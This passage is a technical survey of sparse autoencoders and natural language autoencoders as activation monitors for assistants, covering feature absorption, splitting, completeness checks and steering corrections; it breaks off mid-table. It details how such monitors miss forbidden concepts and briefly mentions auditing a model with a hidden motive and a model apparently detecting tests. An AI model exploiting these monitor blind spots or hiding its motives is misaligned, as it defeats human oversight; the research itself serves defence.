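In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured feature recovery on artificial activations built from features they had made up. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them, at strengths near 1. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared about 20,000 times as often as the rarest.

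They then trained four SAE designs on these activations. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each activation, and BatchTopK keeps that number on average across a batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, exactly matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

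All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, about 220 to 290 of the 3,200. Almost all of these were among the most common features. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three features but explained about 67% of the variance.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to real models. The artificial features appeared independently of each other, whereas real ones often appear together, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. But the artificial space was also unusually crowded. When one feature is read, interference from the others has a standard deviation of about 0.45 times that feature's strength, compared with about 0.16 if 100 features were active in 4,096 dimensions. TopK's advantage also disappeared on activations from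 a real model. The preference for common features is more likely to hold in real models, since it matches what *Scaling Monosemanticity* found in Claude.

### Partly random dictionaries

Nobody can check feature recovery directly in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three altered versions. One kept the decoder's random starting directions throughout training, and another kept the encoder's. In the third, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

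The probing test measures how well the best single latent classifies texts, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latents between two cities, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but keep French as its language. These are the results for BatchTopK.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
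| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In a test of interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The SAE kept near its random start scored 0.88, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. A latent can therefore have a convincing label and pass this test even if training has barely moved its direction.

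The result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. No single altered version matched the trained SAE on every test, and each version still had some trained parts. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have one of 0.6 to a real feature, so a direction kept near its random start can still learn. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68. Shi and colleagues add that the editing test barely separates any of the versions in the other two layers studied, and that a random decoder did much worse than a trained one in a test on a known circuit in GPT-2.

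A list of permitted latents uses only the encoder, so a latent with an arbitrary decoder direction could still detect fraud reliably. But the builder has to measure whether it does on labelled texts, because a clear description and a good average score are not evidence of reliable detection.

### The unexplained remainder

Researchers often call the reconstruction error "dark matter". Shi and colleagues report a formula that Joshua Engels and others fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

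unexplained share of variance = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. It gives the following values:

| Latents | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 33,554,432 | 20% |

Wider dictionaries shrink the remainder, but more and more slowly. According to the formula, the remainder never falls below 18.6%. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes anyone tested, and a different kind of dictionary might do better.

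The remainder seems to be a mixture. Part of it comes from features too rare to have a latent, and another part may be activity spread across many dimensions, which a sum of a few latents cannot reproduce. The SAE also adds errors because the penalty on activity makes latents respond too weakly. In the recipe example, the error was (0.2, 0.1), where the 0.2 was cooking that the SAE had understated and the 0.1 was the trace of poison. The cooking would therefore have counted most toward a limit on the size of the error.

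Engels and others found that a simple linear formula could predict the size of the error from the activation, accounting for 70–95% of the variation in error size. Texts that were hard for a small dictionary also tended to be hard for a large one. The average error over general web text may therefore mislead a bank, whose letters and account tables could be much easier or harder to reconstruct.

A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on a model's behavior. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's activity for a concept into two parts. One part, chosen for its influence on the model's words, held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the matching part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. In another study, a dictionary used 593 latents for a direction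 that had no effect on the output beyond the first token. So an unexplained 20% of the variance could matter a great deal or hardly at all.

### Curved features

Curved features, such as the circle of weekdays, can use up latents that would otherwise go to rare concepts. An SAE has only straight directions, so it covers a circle with many latents, each responding to a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this becomes a problem. They assumed that training assigns each latent where it reduces the loss most. An ordinary feature needs one latent, and a second adds nothing. On a curve, each further latent may improve the fit a little. If the curved feature is common enough, that small improvement reduces the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature would.

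Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary with 100 million latents, where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple. The dictionary found only 3 million features, because the curve took nearly all the other latents. The researchers do not know whether real dictionaries behave like this. When they trained small SAEs on curved features that also varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping. If real dictionaries do the same, the problem would be much milder.

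Curves make a permission harder to define even if they waste few latents. Most of the dictionaries in one study of Llama 3.1 8B had separate latents for the decade and the last digit of a year. A builder who wants to permit dates has to find all of these latents, or the bank's assistant may stop whenever a customer mentions a loan from 1987.

### Do two dictionaries agree?

If a dictionary lists the features of a model, a second dictionary trained on the same model should list roughly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested this on GPT-2 with two small dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, trained from different random starts. About 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

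Larger dictionaries and stricter criteria give much lower figures. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. They paired latents one to one, using both encoder and decoder directions. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to that of the 500-million-token dictionary, so a builder who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would have a dictionary whose latents more data would largely replace.

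The disagreement may matter less than it appears from these figures. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which the latents that reappeared in independent runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording, but as a group they covered much the same part of the space in every run. Different dictionaries apparently divide up the same information in different ways.

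Common concepts such as payments are therefore likely to survive retraining. Rare harms are a bigger worry because latents for rare concepts are the most likely to be missing or to change. Builders comparing dictionaries should also start each one from different random values. In earlier work, one design appeared very stable only because every run started from the same values.

### Does a dictionary describe the model or its data?

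The dependence on frequency supports the more basic objection that a dictionary may summarise the texts used to build it rather than how the model works. SAEs produce plausible latents even for transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. These transformers still give similar texts somewhat similar activations, which an SAE can sort by subject. A list of such subjects might omit the general methods a model uses to plan or solve problems, which are likely to matter more for safety.

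The chess results are good evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Dictionaries scored 0.48 for coverage on the trained model and 0.11 on a random model with the same design. For reconstructing the whole board from the latents, the scores were 0.85 on the trained model and 0.01 on the random one. So the dictionaries captured much that the model had learned and that was not obvious from the text of the moves.

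Some latents also correspond to steps in a computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes one that responds to functions in code that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. When the researchers activated it artificially on code that did no addition, Sonnet behaved as if it had been asked to add. A latent that only summarized the words in the code would not explain that result. But this example was selected, so it doesn't show how many of the model's other methods have a latent.

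A defender of allowlists could also reply that enforcing a permission requires good detection, not a full explanation of the model. This is reasonable while the bank's traffic resembles the data used to train and test the dictionary, but weaker for unfamiliar inputs, where the dictionary will be least reliable if the objection is even partly right.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* could not determine whether a concept had to be common in the model's training data to get a latent, or only in the SAE's, because the two datasets were so similar. If the SAE's data matters, a pharmacy can improve its chance of getting a suitable latent by adding thousands of texts about poisoning to that data.

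### Descriptions instead of a fixed list

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes each activation in ordinary text instead of using a fixed dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction.

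In principle, a description can mention any concept that has a name, however rare, or a plan that combines several. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data that implanted the motive, auditors succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. NLA descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

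However, an NLA can reconstruct an activation well from a description that is mostly false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance, but note that the training objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small Qwen model by starting one NLA from sensible summaries of texts and another from deliberately false ones. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, though 99.3% of the second NLA's claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main stage of training. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with 64% of its claims about general themes correct, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details.

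Small errors are especially hard to catch. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat fluent versions of itself containing one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise argues that good reconstruction does not confirm any single claim. For the pharmacy assistant, permission depends on the one claim that separates "warns about a poison" from "recommends a poison".

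NLAs are improving. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and earlier tokens, and ended training with a short phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Simply training for longer kept improving reconstruction, but it made the descriptions less informative about how the model solved maths problems and when a text was written.

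An NLA is also too slow to check every token. Anthropic says it generates hundreds of tokens per activation, so describing a 300-token reply at a single layer would take at least 60,000 generated tokens. It is more useful for finding concepts that a dictionary lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so a builder should look for recurring themes and confirm each one with a probe.

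### A completeness check

A builder with access to a model's activations can test a dictionary before relying on it. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not established standards.

1. Draw 300 concepts at random from the job's documents and from records of fraud or misuse. Note how often each appears in the SAE's training data.
2. For each concept, collect 200 texts that involve it and 200 similar texts that do not, in every language that customers use. Set half of each group aside for testing.
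3. Train a probe on the first half. If it fails on the second half, the layer may not represent the concept at all, so try another layer before blaming the dictionary.
4. Use the first half to choose the latent that best detects the concept. Count the concept as covered if the latent responds to at least 90% of the test texts that involve it and at most 1% of the others.
5. Repeat step 4 on a second dictionary trained from a different random start, and on partly random ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their altered versions on the same data and comparing the results test by test.
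6. For concepts without a latent, find out where the information went.

Step 6 needs only the probe's direction b. Since h = ĥ + e, the probe's score splits exactly into two parts:

b · h = b · ĥ + b · e

In the recipe example, a probe for poisons with b = (0, 1) gives 0.1 = 0 + 0.1, so the entire signal is in the error. If most of the signal is in the reconstruction instead, a combination of other latents carries the concept, and the builder should check whether the permitted list includes them.

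If all 300 concepts have a latent, the builder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of concepts drawn in the same way lack one. If only 60% have one, as with the London boroughs, 120 are missing. The builder needs probes with their own limits for the harmful ones. For those the job requires, the builder can add more texts about them to the SAE's training data and retrain it.

The check covers only concepts that somebody could draw from the documents. To look for others, the builder can sort ordinary conversations by reconstruction error, read the top 1%, and run an NLA on the tokens where the error is largest. Any theme that recurs there is a candidate for the next round of probes.

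## Checking for split and absorbed features

A dictionary that passes a completeness check can still mislead the person who writes the permission. A latent may activate on most cases of a concept but fail to activate on the rest, because narrower latents activate on those instead. Its label doesn't show this gap, because people write labels from texts that activate a latent and rarely look for texts that should have activated it but didn't.

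### One concept, several latents

A small dictionary might have one latent for all punctuation. A larger one trained on the same activations might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, and none for punctuation in general. This is called feature splitting, and *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses punctuation to illustrate it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L".

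To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the single best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. If adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the concept as split.

Suppose the bank's builder permits "punctuation" in the small dictionary and later moves to the larger one. There, the builder permits the latents for commas and full stops but overlooks the one for question marks, so the assistant can no longer ask customers questions. The effects of smaller gaps also add up over a long reply.

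Splitting therefore tends to make an allowlist too strict, which customers will soon complain about. Splitting is more dangerous for a ban. For example, a ban on the latent for threats of violence does not block threats of legal action if those have their own latent.

### The first-letter experiments

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still exists and appears to work. Chanin and colleagues studied it with spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts asking for the first letter of a word, recorded the activation at that word, and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. Using the probes as the reference, they compared each one with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. In every dictionary they tested, the latents were worse than the probes at detecting first letters.

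In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and "SHORT", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

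The model was using that contribution. Deleting latent 1085 hurt the model's spelling of "short" far more than deleting any other latent. Deleting it didn't have much effect after the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe.

To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly while all of the letter's own latents were silent. For up to 200 of these words per letter, they estimated how much each remaining latent contributed to the correct answer. A word counted as absorbed if the most important latent had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and clearly outweighed the next one. The absorption rate is then

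absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

This is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where the general latent responds only weakly or where several latents share its role. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a version of the same test. Standard BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents had average absorption rates of 19% on Gemma 2 2B, 15% on Llama 3 8B and only 0.7% on Qwen3 8B, so a builder can't assume that a figure for one model applies to another. Spelling is also unusually prone to absorption, because the word "short" always starts with S. A concept like threatening someone is tied more loosely to particular words and subjects, so its rate could be quite different.

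### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors representing two features, for instance "starts with S" and "the word short". The second feature occurs only alongside the first, so the activations to reconstruct are w₁ and w₁ + w₂.

An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs w₁ + w₂ with both latents active at strength 1. The penalty on activity, known as the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the strengths, so this costs 2λ. Now replace the second latent with one that points along w₁ + w₂. Directions in a dictionary normally have length 1, so the new direction is (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and it needs a strength of √2 to reproduce the activation:

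√2 × (w₁ + w₂)/√2 = w₁ + w₂

The reconstruction is just as good, but the penalty is √2 λ, or about 1.41λ, which is 29% lower. For this to work, the general latent has to stay silent when the second feature is present. The ordinary encoder can do that with these two formulas:

z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − w₂) · h)
z₂ = ReLU(√2 w₂ · h)

For h = w₁, the general and merged latents have activations of 1 and 0, and for h = w₁ + w₂, they have activations of 0 and √2. The general latent has effectively become "starts with S, except for short". TopK designs have no L1 penalty but create the same incentive, because the merged latent uses only one of the k active latents allowed per input, instead of two.

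The incentive depends on the second feature never appearing alone. If it sometimes appeared alone, the dictionary could not reconstruct w₂ from w₁ and w₁ + w₂, since strengths can't be negative. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a small SAE trained on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned exactly the merged direction and the silent general latent derived above. The other two features were unaffected.

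Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature has strength 3 and the specific one has strength 1, the same formulas give z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1.41. The general latent still responds, but too weakly, so any rule that sets a maximum strength could miss a violation.

### A threat inside a permitted latent

Suppose the bank lets its assistant send final notices about unpaid debts but doesn't let it threaten anyone. Every final notice in the SAE's training data contained a threat, so the "final notices" latent has absorbed the threat feature. The first number in each activation is the strength of "threat", and the second is the strength of "final notice". The "threats" latent points along (1, 0), and the "final notices" latent points along (0.71, 0.71). The list permits "final notices" and leaves out "threats". The last column shows a probe that reads the first number directly and has a limit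 of 0.5.

| Reply | Activation | "Threats" | "Final notices" | List | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat with no notice | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | stop | stop |
| Threatening final notice | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | pass | stop |
| Final notice with a severe threat | (3, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | stop | stop |
| Polite final notice | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | pass | pass |

In the second row, a permitted latent carries a concept that the builder never permitted, while the latent for that concept stays at zero. The "threats" latent activates only when the threat is stronger than the notice, so a reply that reads more strongly as a final notice can contain a stronger threat and still pass the list.

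The list also can't distinguish the threatening notice from the polite one, because their latents are identical. A limit on the reconstruction error would make matters worse, because it could stop only the polite notice. The dictionary reconstructs both as (1, 1), which is exactly right for the threatening notice but wrong for the polite one.

Absorption can also make a rule stop harmless cases, if its list permits a general latent but not the specific one that has absorbed part of it. The pharmacy's rule has a similar weakness because it relies on latents such as "warning". If a narrower latent for carbon monoxide alarms has absorbed "warning" in that context, the rule may stop a legitimate warning.

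### Mixed directions and the wrong number of active latents

Hedging is a related fault in which a latent's direction includes parts of other features that tend to occur with its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that it happens when too few latents are allowed to be active per token. They built artificial data from five features, with two active on average, and made the first correlate with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned every feature correctly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution.

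Negative correlations also mix features, but with the opposite sign. In the paper's example, the latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of Harry Potter, because the two subjects rarely appear together. In the bank's dictionary, the latent for complaints could contain some of "threat", since angry customers often complain and threaten together. Its strength would then no longer measure complaints alone, so any maximum set for it would be unreliable.

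When an SAE is allowed too few active latents, training favors latents that mix features. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE to five active latents. The trained dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing between them by reconstruction error would select the wrong one. Allowing too many active latents also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas allowing too few affected every latent.

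They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. To estimate the right number, they suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of directions in the dictionary. This average was lowest at the correct number in the artificial data, and in Gemma 2 2B its minimum coincided with the best performance on probing tasks. Starting training with too many active latents and gradually reducing the number also helps, since SAEs that started with too few never fully recovered.

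Specific features can also disappear into a general one, the opposite of what happened to "short". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, also call this absorption. They model each member of a family, such as apple or pear in the family of fruit, as a shared direction plus α times a direction of its own. Let λ now be a fixed price for each active latent. If k members are present at once, giving each its own latent costs kλ. Using only the shared latent costs λ plus an error of α²k, which is cheaper when

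λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.2 and three members present, the threshold is 0.3. With only one member present, the shared latent never gives a lower loss. SAEs trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. For the pharmacy, a permitted "medicines" latent could therefore stand for a prescription of three drugs, including one that the assistant should not discuss. Whatever distinguishes that drug would end up in the reconstruction error.

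### Dictionaries designed to avoid absorption

One remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the first 1/32 of the latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 1/8, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A general latent in the smallest dictionary must therefore still fire on "short", even if a larger dictionary adds a specific latent for that word. In the derivation above, if the general latent didn't fire on w₁ + w₂, the smallest dictionary's squared error would rise from 1 to 2, while the penalty would fall by only about 0.06 with λ = 0.1.

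*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the idea on artificial data in which specific features always appear with a general one, just as every comma is also a punctuation mark. The standard SAE's general latent did not activate whenever a specific feature appeared. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this problem.

C2R (cross-sample consistency regularization) adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of activations. It pairs each latent with the one whose direction is most similar. For each latent in the pair, it takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared strengths across the batch. It then adds the two values and multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity of the directions, so the penalty is zero when the directions are at right angles.

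A batch with 100 activations equal to w₁ and four equal to w₁ + w₂ shows why this discourages absorption. The ordinary L1 penalty is 108 for separate latents and 105.7 for absorbed ones, so it favours absorption. The sum of square roots is 12.2 for separate latents and 12.8 for absorbed ones, because a few more responses add little to the square root for a latent that already responds often. The cosine factor increases this difference, since it is 0 for the separate pair and 0.5 for the absorbed one. The mathematical guarantee holds only under a condition on how strong and common the general feature is. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the absorbed pairs they checked met this condition.

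They compared absorption rates for four designs. OrtSAE penalises similar directions without considering how active the latents are.

| Design | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| C2R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, and the others come from single runs. Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest rates on Gemma and Llama. Jin and colleagues favour C2R because it preserves the model's predictions better, but the difference is small. C2R scored 0.963 on Gemma and Matryoshka scored 0.960, where 1 means that predictions are unchanged. For a permission list, lower absorption is probably worth that loss. Still, a 3.6% rate would be serious for a forbidden concept if the missed cases were in a subject that the bank discusses every day.

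The same tests give little information about splitting because few letters were split. Each letter needed about 1.1 latents with BatchTopK and 1.04 with C2R on Gemma. Richer concepts such as punctuation or threats may split much more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested dictionaries don't guarantee the same latents in every training run, so they don't make a permission list portable.

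Cao and colleagues propose the Tree SAE, which assigns latents to parents and lets each child respond only when its parent does. On GPT-2, its absorption was about as low as a Matryoshka SAE's, and it reconstructed activations better. The structure suits permissions because a rule that keeps a parent at zero also keeps its whole branch at zero. But more of its latents never respond to anything, and some children are barely related to their parents, so a builder who permits a parent still has to inspect each child.

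### 200 fits without the predicted merging

The √2 argument shows that one of two dictionaries has a lower loss, but not that training will find it. A research agenda called MAIS proves that for two such features, the best possible dictionary has one latent for the general feature and one for the merged direction. It also proposes an experiment to map when SAEs with many features recover the true directions and when they merge them.

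Plascencia (2026) carried out part of that experiment in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The data contained 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time. In some settings, up to half of the features occurred only alongside a partner. To count as recovery, every feature had to have its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. To count as a merge, a latent had to be very close to a combination of two features.

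None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. They reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their directions matched few of the true ones. Depending on the setting, the median feature's best match had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.73. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Splits appeared only in dictionaries with 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs.

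Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then used a faster and more common training method to train 3,300 more SAEs, covering all 165 settings in the proposal, and again found no full recovery and no merges. A third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features. Making more features depend on a partner had little effect, even when every feature belonged to such a pair.

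The result doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the best dictionary for two features and assumes ideal strengths for each activation. A real SAE is trained on limited data and has to calculate those strengths with a simple encoder while hundreds of features interfere. Plascencia leaves open which of these differences is responsible. The dependent features were also 32 times rarer than the others, so merging them would have reduced the training loss less.

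It also doesn't show that absorption is unusual in practice, since many real dictionaries exhibit it. The experiment used only the basic design with an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs did much better in the similarly crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues, although that test used a looser criterion for recovery. The theory gives a builder good reason to look for absorption but doesn't estimate how much to expect. A dictionary without any merges may still have few correct latents.

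### Comparing latents with probes

For each concept the list should exclude, the builder can train a probe with a direction b of length 1 and run it over several thousand texts. The training texts must separate the concept from the contexts it usually appears in. If every threat in them appears in a final notice, the probe will learn the merged direction too, so they should include polite final notices and other kinds of threats.

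The probe's score can then be divided among the latents. If latent j has strength z_j and direction d_j, its contribution is

z_j × (b · d_j)

For the threatening notice, the "final notices" latent contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which is the whole score. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption when the concept's own latents do not activate and the largest other contribution is at least 40% of the score. It counts partial absorption when the concept's own latents activate but account for too little of the score. Both measures are useful here because screening by direction alone can miss a latent like 1085, which can activate strongly enough to compensate for its weak similarity to the probe.

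If a permitted latent often carries a forbidden concept, the simplest repair is to keep the list and also limit the probe's score, b · h ≤ τ. The limit should apply to the activation h, not to the SAE's reconstruction, because the reconstruction would show a threat in the polite notice.

### Grouping related latents

The splitting test also shows which latents belong together, so that the builder can permit or exclude them as a group.

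Unrelated latents can be active on the same tokens. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times of day and days of the week that was weakly active on every token that activated a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". Another latent had no clear meaning but responded to about 20% of all tokens, so it looked like the parent of many others. They therefore also train a probe for the narrower concept and check that both latents' directions are among the five most similar to the probe's. A builder can use the same check before adding a latent to a group.

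A builder might try to isolate a special case, such as threats of legal action, by requiring several latents to be active together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that this can fail however many latents the dictionary has. With a ReLU encoder, the activations that turn on a given set of latents form a convex region. If activations for other threats lie between those for legal threats, any such region that includes all the legal threats will also include some of the others. A single linear probe has the same limitation, so the builder would need a curved boundary or a different layer.

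### Repeating the test across dictionary sizes

The last check is to train dictionaries of several sizes, translate the list from one dictionary to another, and compare the decisions. Translating the list requires matching latents, either by their directions or by the text they respond to. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that these two methods can disagree completely. Two latents can have the same direction but never respond to the same text, or have perpendicular directions and always respond together.

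Their own method matches latents by how they respond to the same documents, and can match one latent to several. It divides each latent's share of the total squared activity among the latents of the other dictionary. In a small model trained on children's stories, two dictionaries each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 54.76% of the second latent's activity. A builder who permitted the second latent because the first was on the list would also permit the other 45% of the second's activity, which corresponds to different latents in the original dictionary.

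Across three models and two dictionary sizes, the weakest and rarest latents together made up about 10% of total activity but accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between dictionaries. In some models, the disagreement also varied with the subject of the text, so the bank should match latents using its own letters and conversations.

After translating the list, the builder can run both versions on the same harmless and forbidden texts and read every case where they disagree. If the larger dictionary stops a harmless text that the smaller one passed, the translation has probably missed part of a split concept. Forbidden texts that only the larger dictionary passes are more urgent, because wider dictionaries absorb more. The builder can use the probe contributions to find which permitted latent let each one through.

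## Keeping the model inside the region

A check on activations protects people only if it leads to action. An operator can stop the reply, alter the activation while the reply continues, or change the model beforehand so that it breaks the rule less often.

| Response | What happens | Main cost | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag or refuse | the software stops the reply or calls a reviewer | false alarms interrupt harmless replies | severe harms and narrow jobs |
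| Make the smallest correction | the software moves the activation back towards the boundary, and the reply continues | garbled text, or a violation that nobody notices | frequent, slight violations |
| Rebuild from permitted latents | the software discards whatever the permitted latents don't describe | lost ability | narrow jobs that the dictionary covers well |
| Train the model | the developer changes the weights in advance | training data, and a less trustworthy monitor | violations that recur in a known form |
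| Limit the computation | the model answers with part of its network switched off | lost ability on hard requests | harms that require specialised skill |

### Stopping the reply

Flagging logs every violation and leaves the model unchanged, so replies that pass the check are as good as before. Its drawback is false alarms. In tests of the Safety Polytope, answering every violation with "Sorry" cut Ministral-8B's MMLU score by more than half.

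*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's Moderation API as a prompt filter on four models and 12 kinds of jailbreak. Filtering raised safety scores from 53–68% to 79–84%, where 100% means that no reply gave any harmful help. The API classifies text, so the test doesn't measure a check on activations, but it does indicate what simple blocking can achieve. The paper assumed that the filter didn't reduce the models' abilities, which ignores any harmless requests that it blocked.

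The right fallback depends on the assistant's job. A customer has to wait for a clerk if the bank's assistant stops halfway through a letter. But if the pharmacy's assistant stops while giving advice about an overdose, someone could die, so its fallback should at least give the emergency number.

### Generation as a path

Activation capping and the polytope's correction step both alter the activation and let the reply continue. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which does this with curved boundaries and replaces the polytope's slow search with a formula.

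The method treats a reply as a path. Each token produces a new activation at layer 20, so a 300-token reply passes through 300 points. The step from one point to the next is h_t − h_(t−1). A barrier function b is zero or positive for activations inside the allowed region and negative for those outside it. Engineers use such functions to keep robots away from obstacles.

A step u satisfies the barrier condition if

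∇b(h_t) · u + α b(h_t) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇b points in the direction in which b rises fastest, so the first term measures how quickly the step raises b. The operator chooses the strength α, which is a positive number. Inside the region, the step may lower b, but by less as the path nears the boundary. Outside, b is negative, so the step has to raise it.

When an activation falls outside, BarrierSteer looks for the step that satisfies the condition and differs least from the model's own. For a single barrier, the answer is

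u = (h_t − h_(t−1)) + λ ∇b(h_t)

λ = max(0, −∇b(h_t) · (h_t − h_(t−1)) − α b(h_t)) / ‖∇b(h_t)‖²

The model then continues from h_(t−1) + u instead of h_t.

For example, suppose the second number in an activation measures how threatening the bank's letter is, with a limit of 2. Then b(h) = 2 − h₂, and its gradient is (0, −1). With α = 0.01, the correction works as follows:

| Previous activation | Current activation | b | Model's step | Corrected step | Result |
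|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (4, 3) | −1 | (1, 2) | (1, −0.01) | (4, 0.99) |
| (3, 3) | (4, 4) | −2 | (1, 1) | (1, −0.02) | (4, 2.98) |

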